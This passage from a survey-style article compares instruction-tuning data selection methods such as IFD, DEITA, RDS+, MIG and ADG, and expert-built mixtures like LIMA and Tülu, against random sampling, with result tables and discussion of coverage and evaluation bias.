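| MMLU | 45.4 | 42.6 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K | 16.6 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 33.9 |
| BBH | 40.7 | 39.1 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 42.9 |
| TydiQA | 50.7 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 54.9 |
| HumanEval | 27.9 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 57.9 | 88.2 | 78.0 | 46.6 | 88.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.2 | 45.9 | 42.3 | 29.0 | 44.6 | 53.5 |
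| Average | 42.2 | 38.7 | 46.4 | 41.1 | 35.8 | 50.5 |

On average, IFD did worse than balanced random selection, and the gap was wider with the larger pool. Top perplexity, middle perplexity and one of the two embedding methods also got worse as the pool grew. For these scores, the examples at the very top of the ranking seem less useful than those slightly further down.

On AlpacaEval, though, IFD beat balanced random selection by more than 12 points with both pools. Most of its deficit comes from SQuAD, which has short reference answers. Without SQuAD, the gap shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.3 with the small pool and from 5.3 to 1.1 with the large one. IFD could therefore be a reasonable choice for building a chatbot, but it is a poor choice for a system that needs to extract short answers from documents.

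The results are similar when one large set is used for all seven tests. With 326,000 examples from the full pool, IFD averaged 35.7 and balanced random selection 47.5. Only RDS+ (50.9) and an embedding method (48.0) beat balanced random selection.

RDS+ won by a wide margin, but it selected data using sample questions from the same kind of test on which Ivison's group then evaluated the model. IFD and random selection had no such information. RDS+ also selected a separate 10,000 examples for each test, so its average combines the scores of seven specialised models. It is also the group's own variant, and they compared several versions of it on these tests before choosing one.

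The results of RDS+ depend on the queries it uses to select data. When questions from WildChat replaced the sample test questions, RDS+ averaged 47.8 with 326,000 examples, about the same as balanced random selection. With queries from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user prompts, it averaged 50.4, nearly as good as with the sample test questions.

The Arena Hard result did not carry over to another pool. When Ivison's group selected 939,000 examples from the data behind Tülu 3 and trained Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ averaged 76.1 with the sample test questions as the query set and 67.3 with Arena Hard. The two random baselines averaged 74.6 and 74.7. A poor query set can therefore make selection much worse than random sampling, and poor query sets are hard to identify in advance.

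### IFD and DEITA as baselines in newer papers

Researchers who introduce a new method also have to run the older ones for comparison. They want their own method to win but care little whether IFD beats random selection, so their comparisons between baselines are more trustworthy than the lead they report for their own method.

Two of these papers include an ordinary random sample. One is by Chen and colleagues, who proposed MIG. The other, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), proposes ADG. (This is not the Li group that introduced IFD.) ADG has the model write five answers to each instruction with high randomness. It scores the instruction by how far apart the answers lie in embedding space and by whether they spread in several directions or only one. It then takes the highest-scoring examples from each of 1,000 clusters.

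The table gives the average score for random selection and how many points each method scored above or below it. The two papers average scores from different tests, so rows are comparable only within a paper.

| New method | Pool and budget | Model | Random | IFD | DEITA | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | Tulu 3, 50,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.81 | −0.73 | +1.02 | +3.51 |
| MIG | Tulu 3, 50,000 | Mistral 7B | 48.51 | – | −0.82 | +3.22 |
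| MIG | Tulu 3, 50,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 57.32 | – | +0.79 | +2.49 |
| MIG | OpenHermes, 50,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 44.34 | – | +2.74 | +3.87 |
| MIG | Xsota, 6,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.81 | – | +0.34 | +1.99 |
| ADG | Alpaca-GPT4, 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.06 | +2.86 | – | +4.79 |
| ADG | WizardLM, 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 48.03 | +2.16 | – | +3.70 |
| ADG | CoT, 10,000 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.65 | +5.65 | – | +6.46 |
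| ADG | Alpaca-GPT4, 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 66.76 | +0.48 | – | +2.30 |
| ADG | WizardLM, 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 64.74 | −0.61 | – | +2.90 |
| ADG | CoT, 10,000 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 60.13 | +1.71 | – | +2.58 |

(Xsota is a pool of 306,000 examples, mostly conversations, from much the same sources as DEITA's strong pool. CoT has 100,000 examples with written-out reasoning.)

DEITA beat random selection in four of the five settings, which agrees with the AlpacaEval result of Diddee and Ippolito. But Chen's group used a single random sample (seed 42). In Xia's experiments, the average score of a random sample had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points. If the MIG tests are about as noisy, the difference between two single runs varies by roughly a point by chance, and only DEITA's lead of 2.74 on OpenHermes is clearly larger than that.

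The result on Xsota is the most surprising, because Xsota is close to DEITA's original setting and Chen's group used the same 6,000 examples that the DEITA researchers had released. DEITA beat random selection by 1.7 points on chat tests judged by a language model, but trailed it by 1.0 on the tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and IFEval.

DEITA lost to random selection only once, with Mistral 7B, because of HumanEval. The model trained on DEITA's selection solved 11.6% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 42.1% for random selection, and two of the other methods fell below 10%. Scores this low suggest that the models wrote code in a format that the test could not run. On the other five tests in that group, DEITA averaged 64.9 and random selection 63.4.

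IFD did slightly worse than random selection on Tulu 3. As in Ivison's study, it did better on the judged chat tests, by 1.5 points, and worse on the others, by 2.9 points. In the ADG paper, however, IFD beat random selection in five of six settings, and none of the tests there used a judge. IFD computed with GPT-2 beat random selection in all six.

The type of pool may explain the difference. Alpaca-GPT4, WizardLM and CoT each contain examples of one broad kind. OpenHermes, Tulu 3 and Ivison's pool mix chat, academic tasks, maths and code, and selecting by score can change the proportions of each. IFD already lost to random selection on Ivison's 200,000-example sample, so the mixture probably matters more than the pool's size. DEITA's weak pool, where IFD had one of its worst results, was also a mixture. WildChat is a partial exception because it contains only conversations, yet IFD still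 fell below the random range there with Qwen2-7B.

The ADG experiment further trained two models that their developers had already instruction-tuned. Qwen2.5 always did better when trained on a random 10,000 examples than on the whole pool. This could mean that more training on mediocre data did more damage to an already good model, and some of the selected sets may have scored better because they did less damage.

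Two other papers compare IFD and DEITA mainly with training on the whole pool, which is a weaker control than a random sample. *MADS*, which proposes grouping instructions by the neurons they activate, used each method to select 15% of Alpaca-GPT4. It reports the percentage change in score relative to training on the whole pool, averaged over six tests. With Llama 2 7B, scores rose 0.9% with DEITA's selection and fell 5.7% with IFD's. With Llama 3 8B, they fell 2.5% with DEITA's and 5.4% with IFD's.

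Most of IFD's loss comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where its score fell from 56.1 to 41.6 with Llama 2. The researchers scored answers automatically by their similarity to reference answers, which could penalise a model that has learned to write at length.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports almost the opposite result with 10% of Alpaca-GPT4. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on the whole pool, and a winning score of 1 again means parity. IFD scored 1.20 with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.25 with Mistral 7B, while DEITA scored 1.08 and 1.10. IFD also beat DEITA on WizardLM, with 1.19 and 1.29 against 1.11 and 1.14. IFD was the strongest of the older methods here but the weakest in the *MADS* table, on the same pool and at a similar budget. The difference in ranking seems to come from the different tests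 used.

The judged comparisons in that paper also don't correct for length. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval, the Llama model trained on all of WizardLM had a win rate of 14.75%, compared with 12.82% for IFD, 11.42% for DEITA and 13.13% for the new method. These figures need to be read with some caution, because the same paper gives identical AlpacaEval results for the Llama and Mistral models trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4, which is probably a copying error.

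### Why a new method tends to win its own comparison

MIG beat random selection by an average of 3.0 points in its own paper. In the ADG paper, which used MIG as a baseline, its average lead was 1.3 points, and it had no lead on WizardLM with Llama 3. IFD did better than MIG on all three pools with Llama 3. The two papers used different pools and models, so this is not a clean replication, but the smaller lead is what one would expect if part of a method's lead comes from its inventors having set up the experiment.

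People who invent a selection method usually tune it and run the others at their default settings. Li and colleagues, for example, tried different versions of ADG on Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3. The final version scored 50.85, and random selection scored 46.06. Using 500 clusters instead of 1,000 lowered ADG's score to 46.23, and using 2,000 lowered it to 45.91. Sampling the answers with more or less randomness also lowered it, to 48.49 in one case and 42.92 in the other. The seven other versions with printed scores all did worse than plain IFD, which scored 48.92.

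These variants used the same benchmark average as the main comparison, and the main table reports the settings that won on it. Some of their lead is therefore likely to come from fitting those particular tests. It is also odd that doubling or halving the number of clusters removes nearly the whole gain. Someone applying ADG to a new pool would not know the right number, and could end up with results no better than a random sample. The same settings did win on the other pools and on Qwen2.5, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

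Chen's group likewise tuned MIG's tag vocabulary, similarity threshold and scoring function on Tulu 3, using the tests they report. They also chose the budget and number of training passes by trying several values with only MIG and random selection. This may matter, because the average with 50,000 random examples was 49.78 after two passes, 51.81 after three and 50.68 after four, a spread larger than most of DEITA's leads.

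Shortcuts can also hurt the older methods' results. To save time, Chen's group computed IFD without the warm-up, although skipping it had given the IFD researchers their worst selections. The group treated DEITA more carefully in some respects, since MIG relies on DEITA's scores. When the group replaced those scores inside MIG with IFD, the number of tags or a constant value for every example, each replacement gave worse results. This is good evidence for DEITA's scorers, though the test did not use DEITA's own way of building a set.

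The number of seeds also varies. ADG's results are averages over five runs of training and evaluation, the most of any of these papers, but the main table doesn't show the spread. *MADS* and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* report single figures. Xia's and Ivison's groups drew a new sample for each random run but trained only one model on each selected set, so their studies measure how much the random baseline's results vary, but not how much the methods' results do.

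*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* does not compare IFD or DEITA with random selection. Its main table has no random baseline, and the side experiment that does have one, on medical questions, includes neither IFD nor DEITA. In that experiment, the paper's new method beat random selection by large margins. With Llama 3.1 8B and 30% of the data, the model trained on selected data scored 65.3 on the medical part of MMLU, compared with 45.7 for the model trained on a random sample.

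*MADS* has no random row in its main table either. To check whether its method was simply choosing long instructions, the paper compares the method's selection with a random set that has the same distribution of instruction lengths. The random set gained 2.3% over the whole pool, which is more than six of the seven older methods in the main table, including DEITA and IFD. The seventh, SelectIT, gained 3.2%. The paper's own method gained 5.1%, and the paper presents the comparison as a test that the method passed.

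## Why is a random sample hard to beat, and when does selection help?

A random sample keeps the pool's mixture. If 1% of a pool is about statistics, 10,000 random examples will include about 100 on statistics, give or take 10. Selecting by score can drop the whole topic if its examples rank low. This could explain why IFD so often did worse than random selection on mixed pools in the three independent tests.

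Pandia and colleagues study this property, which they call coverage, meaning how closely the mix of example types in a selected set matches the mix in the pool. They argue that difficulty scores fail in fine-tuning because selecting by difficulty draws from only part of the pool.

### Five difficulty scores against random selection

Pandia's group computed five scores and each time trained on the examples that the score rates hardest.

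| Score | What it measures | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How surprising the response is to the model | Highest |
| Confidence | The probability per token that the model gives the response, averaged over the training epochs | Lowest |
| Variability | How much that probability changes between epochs | Highest |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | How much the output's sensitivity to the input words changes between epochs | Highest |
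| Pointwise usable information (PVI) | How much the input helps a model to predict the response | Lowest |

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75% of three multiple-choice question sets: Social IQa (social situations), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CosmosQA (what a passage implies). They chose these sets because training on all the questions raised both models' accuracy by at least 10 points, which leaves room for a good selection to show an effect.

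Random selection was competitive at every budget and often came first. The best difficulty score varied by dataset, with variability doing well on Social IQa and VoG on the other two. With most methods, training on half of the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it, so the datasets contain a lot of repetition.

### Measuring coverage

To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues embed every example with the model before fine-tuning and group the embeddings into k clusters with k-means. Let P(j) be the share of the pool in cluster j, Q(j) the share of the selected set in that cluster, and M(j) the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is then

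JSD = ½ · Σ P(j) · ln(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ · Σ Q(j) · ln(Q(j)/M(j))

where each sum runs over the clusters. It is 0 if the shares are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two sets have no cluster in common.

Suppose a pool is half factual questions and half story requests, and selecting by a score gives 10% questions and 90% stories. The averages M are 0.3 for questions and 0.7 for stories. The first sum is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.087, and the second is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.116. The JSD is the average of the two sums, 0.10.

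| Questions in the selected set | Stories in the selected set | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 52% | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.22 |

JSD depends on the number of clusters, k, so the researchers averaged it over many values of k and ten random seeds. Random selection had the lowest average JSD for every model, question set and budget. Across methods and budgets, the rank correlation between JSD and accuracy ranged from −0.71 (Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA) to −0.90 (OLMo 2 on Social IQa), so models trained on sets that resembled the pool tended to be more accurate.

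But the correlation combines sets of different sizes. A set with 75% of the pool cannot differ much from the pool, and it trains a better model than a 1% set because it is larger. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if coverage did not matter. Pandia and colleagues say they have not shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

### One example from each cluster

They also tested coverage with a selection method that ignores difficulty. To select 500 examples, it uses k-means to group the pool into 500 clusters and takes one random example from each. K-means puts more clusters where texts are dense, so the selection still roughly matches the pool's distribution. Near-copies tend to share a cluster, which contributes only one example.

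On the three question sets, this method did about as well as random selection and only occasionally better. The coverage account predicts this for pools with one kind of task, because a random sample already covers them. Taking the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster did not improve results, and made them worse at small budgets.

Random sampling should have more trouble when the pool is varied and the budget is small. A random sample of 500 examples has about a 60% chance of missing a topic that makes up 0.1% of the pool. Pandia's group therefore repeated the test with OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which mixes many domains. The table shows results for the smallest and largest budgets, 500 and 12,500 examples. This test did not include PVI.

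| Selected by | MMLU, 1% | MMLU, 25% | BBH, 1% | BBH, 25% | HumanEval, 1% | HumanEval, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Confidence | 61.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| VoG | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
| Random sample | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
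| One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |
| Whole pool | 62.2 | 62.2 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 |

Across five budgets and three tests, the cluster method beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, lost three and tied one, but its average lead was only 0.7 points. Random selection's HumanEval score fell from 36.5 with 5% of the pool to 31.1 with 10%, so chance alone can move a score by several points. The evidence against the difficulty scores is stronger, because selecting by perplexity or variability at the smallest budget nearly destroyed performance on BBH.

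### Pointwise usable information and IFD

PVI is the closest relative of IFD among the five scores. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, introduced it to measure how hard an example is for a given family of models. It needs two fine-tuned copies of one model. The first trains on the inputs and their outputs. The second trains on the same outputs with empty inputs, so it learns only how common each output is. For an input x and an output y,

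PVI = log₂ P₁(y given x) − log₂ P₂(y)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities from the first and second copies. If the second copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and the first gives it 0.5, the PVI is 1 bit. If the first gives it only 0.125, the PVI is −1 bit, so the input made the right answer less likely. A wrong label can cause this. Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as acceptable English or not, and found that some had the wrong label.

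The perplexity form of IFD is exp(−I), where I is the same kind of difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens of the response. A low PVI therefore roughly corresponds to a high IFD. The two can disagree when responses differ in length, because PVI uses the total over the response. Suppose the instruction raises the log-probability of a 300-token story by 0.05 nats per token and that of a one-word answer by 3 nats. The story has a PVI of 21.6 bits and an IFD of 0.95, while the one-word answer has a PVI of 4.3 bits and an IFD of 0.05. The story is therefore harder than the one-word answer by IFD but easier by PVI. Multiple-choice answers are all short, so the two scores should mostly agree on Pandia's question sets.

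PVI did not reliably beat random selection there, which is further evidence against IFD's basic idea that the best training examples are those whose input helps least. It is weaker evidence than a test of IFD itself, for two reasons. First, IFD selection discards examples with a score above 1, where the difference is negative, whereas selecting the lowest PVI takes those examples first, along with any wrong labels. Second, Pandia's group computed PVI on the examples that the two copies had trained on, where a memorised answer looks easy, while Ethayarajh's group used examples that the models had not seen.

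PVI is also a poor way to save computation. Both copies train on the whole pool, so selecting the data takes twice as much training as using all of it.

### High scores within clusters

Xia and colleagues tried to restore coverage when selecting data with existing scores. They grouped the OpenHermes pool into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster instead of from the whole pool. The table gives the average of their six test measures.

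| Score | Qwen2-7B, whole ranking | Qwen2-7B, within clusters | Llama 3 8B, whole ranking | Llama 3 8B, within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |

The average rose in six of the eight cases, although SelectIT gained only 0.03 points on Qwen2-7B. Cross-entropy gained the most. Its GSM8K score with Qwen2-7B rose from 55.0 to 81.1, close to the random samples' 82.6, which suggests that the whole ranking had left out most of the useful maths examples.

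Xia's group conclude that diversity matters more than quality. But all eight results from selecting within clusters were still below the average of the random samples, which was 58.1 for Qwen2-7B and 53.0 for Llama 3. Drawing from every cluster seems to have reduced the harm from selecting by score, without making the selection better than a random one.

Quality scores may combine better with coverage than difficulty scores do. Cui and colleagues tested their own method, H-MSAE, which weights coverage by DEITA's quality scores. They report that it beat both a random sample and the full Tülu 3 pool in all their main comparisons, with larger gains on tests scored by a judge than on tests with fixed answers.

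### Length within clusters

Xia's group also tested their length rule, which takes the longest examples from each cluster.

| Pool and model | Longest within clusters | Range of five random samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 58.2 | 57.0–59.3 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.6 | 58.5–59.6 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 56.2 | 51.6–54.0 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 55.5 | 52.8–54.4 |

With Llama 3, this simple rule beat every random sample and every score the researchers tested, and on WildChat it also beat training on the whole pool. With Qwen2-7B, its results fell within the range of the random samples. The researchers suggest that long texts mainly help weaker base models.

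As with DEITA's long conversations, though, the model also gets more text to train on. Xia's group did not compare the rule with random samples that had the same number of tokens, so we can't tell whether long examples are better or whether Llama 3 just needed more text.

### Half top-scored, half random

Another way to protect coverage is to fill part of the set at random. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) tested this in *Train on Validation (ToV)* with a score for a known target task. The gradient product behind LESS is symmetric, so a training step on a query should lower the loss on a candidate by about as much as a step on the candidate lowers the loss on the query. They therefore train the model briefly on the target examples and measure how the loss on each candidate changes. Each round of scoring takes two passes over the pool and needs no gradients for individual candidates.

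They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on up to 8,192 examples from a pool of about 37,000, using 1,024 target examples to guide the selection. They tested five combinations of pool and target from three collections (Slim Orca and two versions of Alpaca), ran each ten times, and measured the loss on unseen examples from the target collection. The score favoured short examples, so they took equal numbers from each of ten length groups.

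Sets with half top-scored and half random examples did better than sets with only top-scored ones in three of the five combinations, and worse in two. Jain and colleagues say random examples can help by adding variety and keeping the scores accurate. Each score estimates the benefit of adding an example to a random set, so it becomes less reliable when all the other examples are top-scored. With a random half, each kind of example also keeps at least about half of its usual share.

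The mixed sets beat fully random ones, though only slightly when the pool and target came from the same collection. They beat LESS in four of the five combinations, but the LESS sets had no random half. Jain's group also did not test training on the 1,024 target examples themselves.

### When the pool contains many bad examples

A random sample reduces repetition and training cost, but it has about the same share of bad examples as the pool. Using a score to filter out bad examples can therefore help more in a worse pool. Suppose a filter removes 80% of the bad examples and, by mistake, 20% of the good ones. It would reduce the share of bad examples from 5% to 1.3% in one pool and from 40% to 14% in another, so the improvement over a random sample is much larger in the second pool in percentage points.

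This fits the results on DEITA's weak pool, where DEITA's own scorers gained most and IFD did badly. The score must be able to detect errors, but difficulty scores can rank examples with errors higher.

Newer papers often support this condition with the wrong comparison, testing selected subsets against the full pool instead of a random sample. Li and colleagues say ADG's gains were largest on noisier pools such as CoT, where it beat training on the whole pool by 4.89 points with Llama 3 and 3.29 with Qwen2.5. With Qwen2.5, though, ADG's lead over a random sample was smaller on CoT than on WizardLM. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* likewise takes the success of 10% subsets over full pools as a sign of redundancy and noise, without comparing them with a random 10%.

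### When the budget is small

Each wasted example matters more when the budget is small. With a large budget, a list of top scorers can include near-copies and still cover most of the useful kinds of example. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares LESS, which takes the highest-scoring candidates, with QSGS, which also avoids redundant examples. With 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, the two differed by only 0.9% on MMLU. When the budget shrank to 0.5%, or about 1,350 examples, the LESS result fell by 5.0% and the QSGS result by 3.2%.

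This comparison covers only two selection methods, so it does not show how far either is ahead of random selection. A bad score also does more harm when the budget is small, as the BBH results for perplexity and variability showed.

### When the target task is known

Nayak and colleagues ran the most careful test of selection for a known task. Earlier studies had changed several things at once, so Nayak's group separated how examples are represented from how they are chosen. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples from the Tülu 2 data for five tasks, with only 8 to 81 example questions per task as the query set, and averaged each result over three runs.

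With the same rule for choosing examples, LESS gradients worked best on BBH, TydiQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). RDS+ representations worked best on GSM8K at every budget. On a programming test, random selection was competitive at the larger budgets.

The selection rule also mattered. The original LESS rule, which ranks candidates by their closest query, did worse than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. Nayak and colleagues suspect that it picks examples close to only some of the queries. Taking turns among the queries worked best at small budgets, while rules that use optimal transport to match the whole distribution of queries did better at larger ones. Coverage therefore matters here too, but of the target task rather than the pool.

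The gains over random selection generally faded as the budget grew. Nayak's group derive an upper limit on the gain in which the main term that depends on the budget B is proportional to

B^(−1/d)

where d is the number of entries in the vectors that represent the examples. This explains little of the fading. LESS vectors have 8,192 entries, and raising B from 500 to 10,000 lowers the term by only 0.04%. If the vectors really varied in only about ten directions, it would fall by 26%, and the researchers note that the effective dimension could be much lower than 8,192. The proof also assumes a simpler, convex kind of model. A more direct reason is that a pool contains only so many examples close to a given task.

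The results also depended on the pool. With the newer Dolci Instruct pool, RDS+ and an ordinary embedding model matched or beat LESS, and no selection method was consistently better at any budget. In some settings, even the strongest method did no better than the base model without fine-tuning. Selecting data for a known task therefore helps mainly when the budget is small, the pool contains relevant examples and the model still has something to learn.

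### Searching over whole recipes

All these methods fix a rule in advance. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a good recipe, meaning a sequence of steps such as filtering by a score, removing near-copies and sampling at random. Its system, AutoSelection, tries 15 recipes. It trains a model on the data each recipe selects, tests that model, and uses a language model and a statistical predictor to choose the next recipe.

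The pool had 90,000 examples, 30,000 each from OpenHermes, the LESS experiments and Alpaca. The table gives the average over GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 17.9 | 38.8 | 45.4 |
| Random sample | 18.8 | 39.4 | 45.0 |
| Highest IFD | 15.0 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Random recipes | 17.7 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
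| AutoSelection | 19.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |

IFD did badly again, mainly because of GSM8K. With the 3B model, it scored 21.2 on that test and the random sample scored 64.6.

The recipe chosen for the 1.5B model filters the data by the variety of word sequences and then by relevance to the target tests, removes near-copies, and takes a random sample of what is left. Reordering the steps, or dropping or replacing one, lowered the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points. These differences are not much larger than the standard deviation between reruns of the same recipe, which was about 0.5.

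AutoSelection also keeps the best of 15 results on the same four tests that the table reports, so its score benefits from luck. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 15 equally good recipes would look about 0.8 points better than it is. That could explain nearly all of the 0.9-point lead over a random sample with Llama, but not the leads of 2.8 and 4.1 points with the Qwen models.

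The search did not use two tests of problems about graphs (networks of points and links), so they are a fairer check. AutoSelection beat the random sample on their average by 1.7, 2.8 and 4.5 points. However, training on the whole pool did better than AutoSelection with the Llama model, and random recipes did as well as AutoSelection with the 3B model. The search also needs 15 training runs, which makes sense only if the chosen data will train a larger model or be reused many times. Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model on sets found with the 1.5B model, and the sets ranked similarly for both models (rank correlation 0.82).

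## How do scored sets compare with sets chosen by experts?

The modern interest in small training sets began with one that people assembled by hand. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. (This is not the Zhou group that wrote IFEval.) The LIMA team wrote 200 of the examples themselves, picked 150 stories by hand from a Reddit forum, and took 50 from an academic collection of language tasks. The other 600 came from wikiHow and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

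The researchers chose those 600 mostly by rule. On Stack Exchange, for example, they spread the sample over topics and took the questions with the most votes. They kept an answer only if it had a vote score of at least 10, was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and avoided the first person. So even this "hand-picked" set relied partly on a score, namely readers' votes.

Crowd workers compared models' answers to 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, and rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it a style of answering. LIMA's win over Alpaca does not show that careful choice of examples was the cause, because the two training sets also differed in size,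 source and who wrote the responses.

### LIMA's tests of quality, diversity and quantity

The paper's smaller experiments are better controlled. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- **Quality.** Filtered Stack Exchange examples beat unfiltered ones by 0.5 points. The unfiltered set is close to a random sample from the same source, so this is the nearest thing to a random baseline in the paper. But the filter also removes short answers, and ChatGPT may have rewarded length.
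- **Diversity.** Stack Exchange data beat wikiHow data, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Length can't explain this result, because the wikiHow responses in LIMA were more than three times as long. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold did not improve the grades.

Another experiment supports the coverage argument from the previous section. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%.

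Zhou and colleagues wrote that building a set like LIMA takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale. AlpaGasus, IFD and DEITA appeared later in 2023, and each replaces some of that effort with a score.

### Why DEITA's win over LIMA settles little

Liu and colleagues compared DEITA directly with LIMA, training LLaMA-1 13B on each set.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
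|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98 |
| Random sample of the strong pool | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91 |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08 |

DEITA had six times as many examples as LIMA. A random sample of DEITA's size also beat LIMA easily, achieving 71% of DEITA's lead on MT-Bench and 91% of its lead on AlpacaEval. Most of the gap therefore comes from the pool and the number of examples rather than the scores.

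DEITA also had an advantage on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, because its set has many conversations and LIMA has none. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, training on LIMA gave an average of 59.8, almost the same as training on 10,000 random examples from DEITA's pool (60.1). A fair comparison of the scores with the experts would use sets of the same size.

DEITA's results against a much larger expert-built set are more impressive. The developers of Tülu 2 mixed 326,000 examples from a dozen sources. LLaMA-2 13B trained on that mixture scored 6.70 on MT-Bench and 78.9% on AlpacaEval, slightly below the 6.79 and 81.1% it scored when trained on 10,000 DEITA examples. But the two sets again came from different sources.

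### The Tülu mixtures against scores and random samples

Ivison and colleagues ran the closest large-scale comparison. Their pools contain the full datasets from which the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 developers drew their mixtures, and each method selected as many examples as the official mixture contains. The table shows the average over seven tests.

| Training data | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 examples | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 examples |
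|---|---|---|
| Official mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| Random, uniform | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced over sources | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| IFD | 35.7 | – |
| RDS+, queries from the tested tasks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, queries from WildChat | 47.8 | – |
| RDS+, queries from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

The official mixture reflects its developers' expertise largely in its proportions. Open Orca makes up 71% of the Tülu 2 pool but only 9% of the official mixture, while ShareGPT's share rises from 2% to 34%. A balanced random sample, which draws equally from every source and requires no expertise, scored 3.0 points higher than uniform sampling, and the official proportions added another 2.0. Most of that 2.0-point gain comes from AlpacaEval. On the other six tests, the official mixture averaged 48.6 and the balanced random sample 48.2.

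The random samples also benefit from the experts' work, because the Tülu developers had already judged every source in the pool worth using. These results therefore don't show how well random sampling would work on unvetted data.

RDS+ beat the Tülu 2 mixture by 1.4 points, but only because of GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 against 22.7. Without that test, the Tülu 2 mixture averaged slightly higher, at 53.9 to 53.5. RDS+ had also used 949 example questions from the same seven tests to select its data. When it used queries from WildChat instead, it did worse than the Tülu 2 mixture, though it did slightly better with queries from Arena Hard.

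IFD beat the Tülu 2 mixture on AlpacaEval, 57.4 to 54.4, but scored 17.0 against 86.9 on SQuAD.

On the Tülu 3 pool, both random samples beat the official mixture. The balanced sample scored higher on six of the seven tests and 0.1 points lower on MMLU, though most of the gaps were small. More than half of the uniform random sample is maths problems from a single source, which probably explains why it scored 81.2 on GSM8K, against the official mixture's 74.3. These results don't show that the Tülu 3 developers chose badly, because none of the tests measures whether a model refuses harmful or unsuitable requests and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. About 12% of the official mixture teaches this, roughly twice that data's share of the pool.

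On this pool, RDS+ with Arena Hard queries had the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but it scored 66.3 on SQuAD, where the official mixture scored 85.5.

### s1: a thousand reasoning examples

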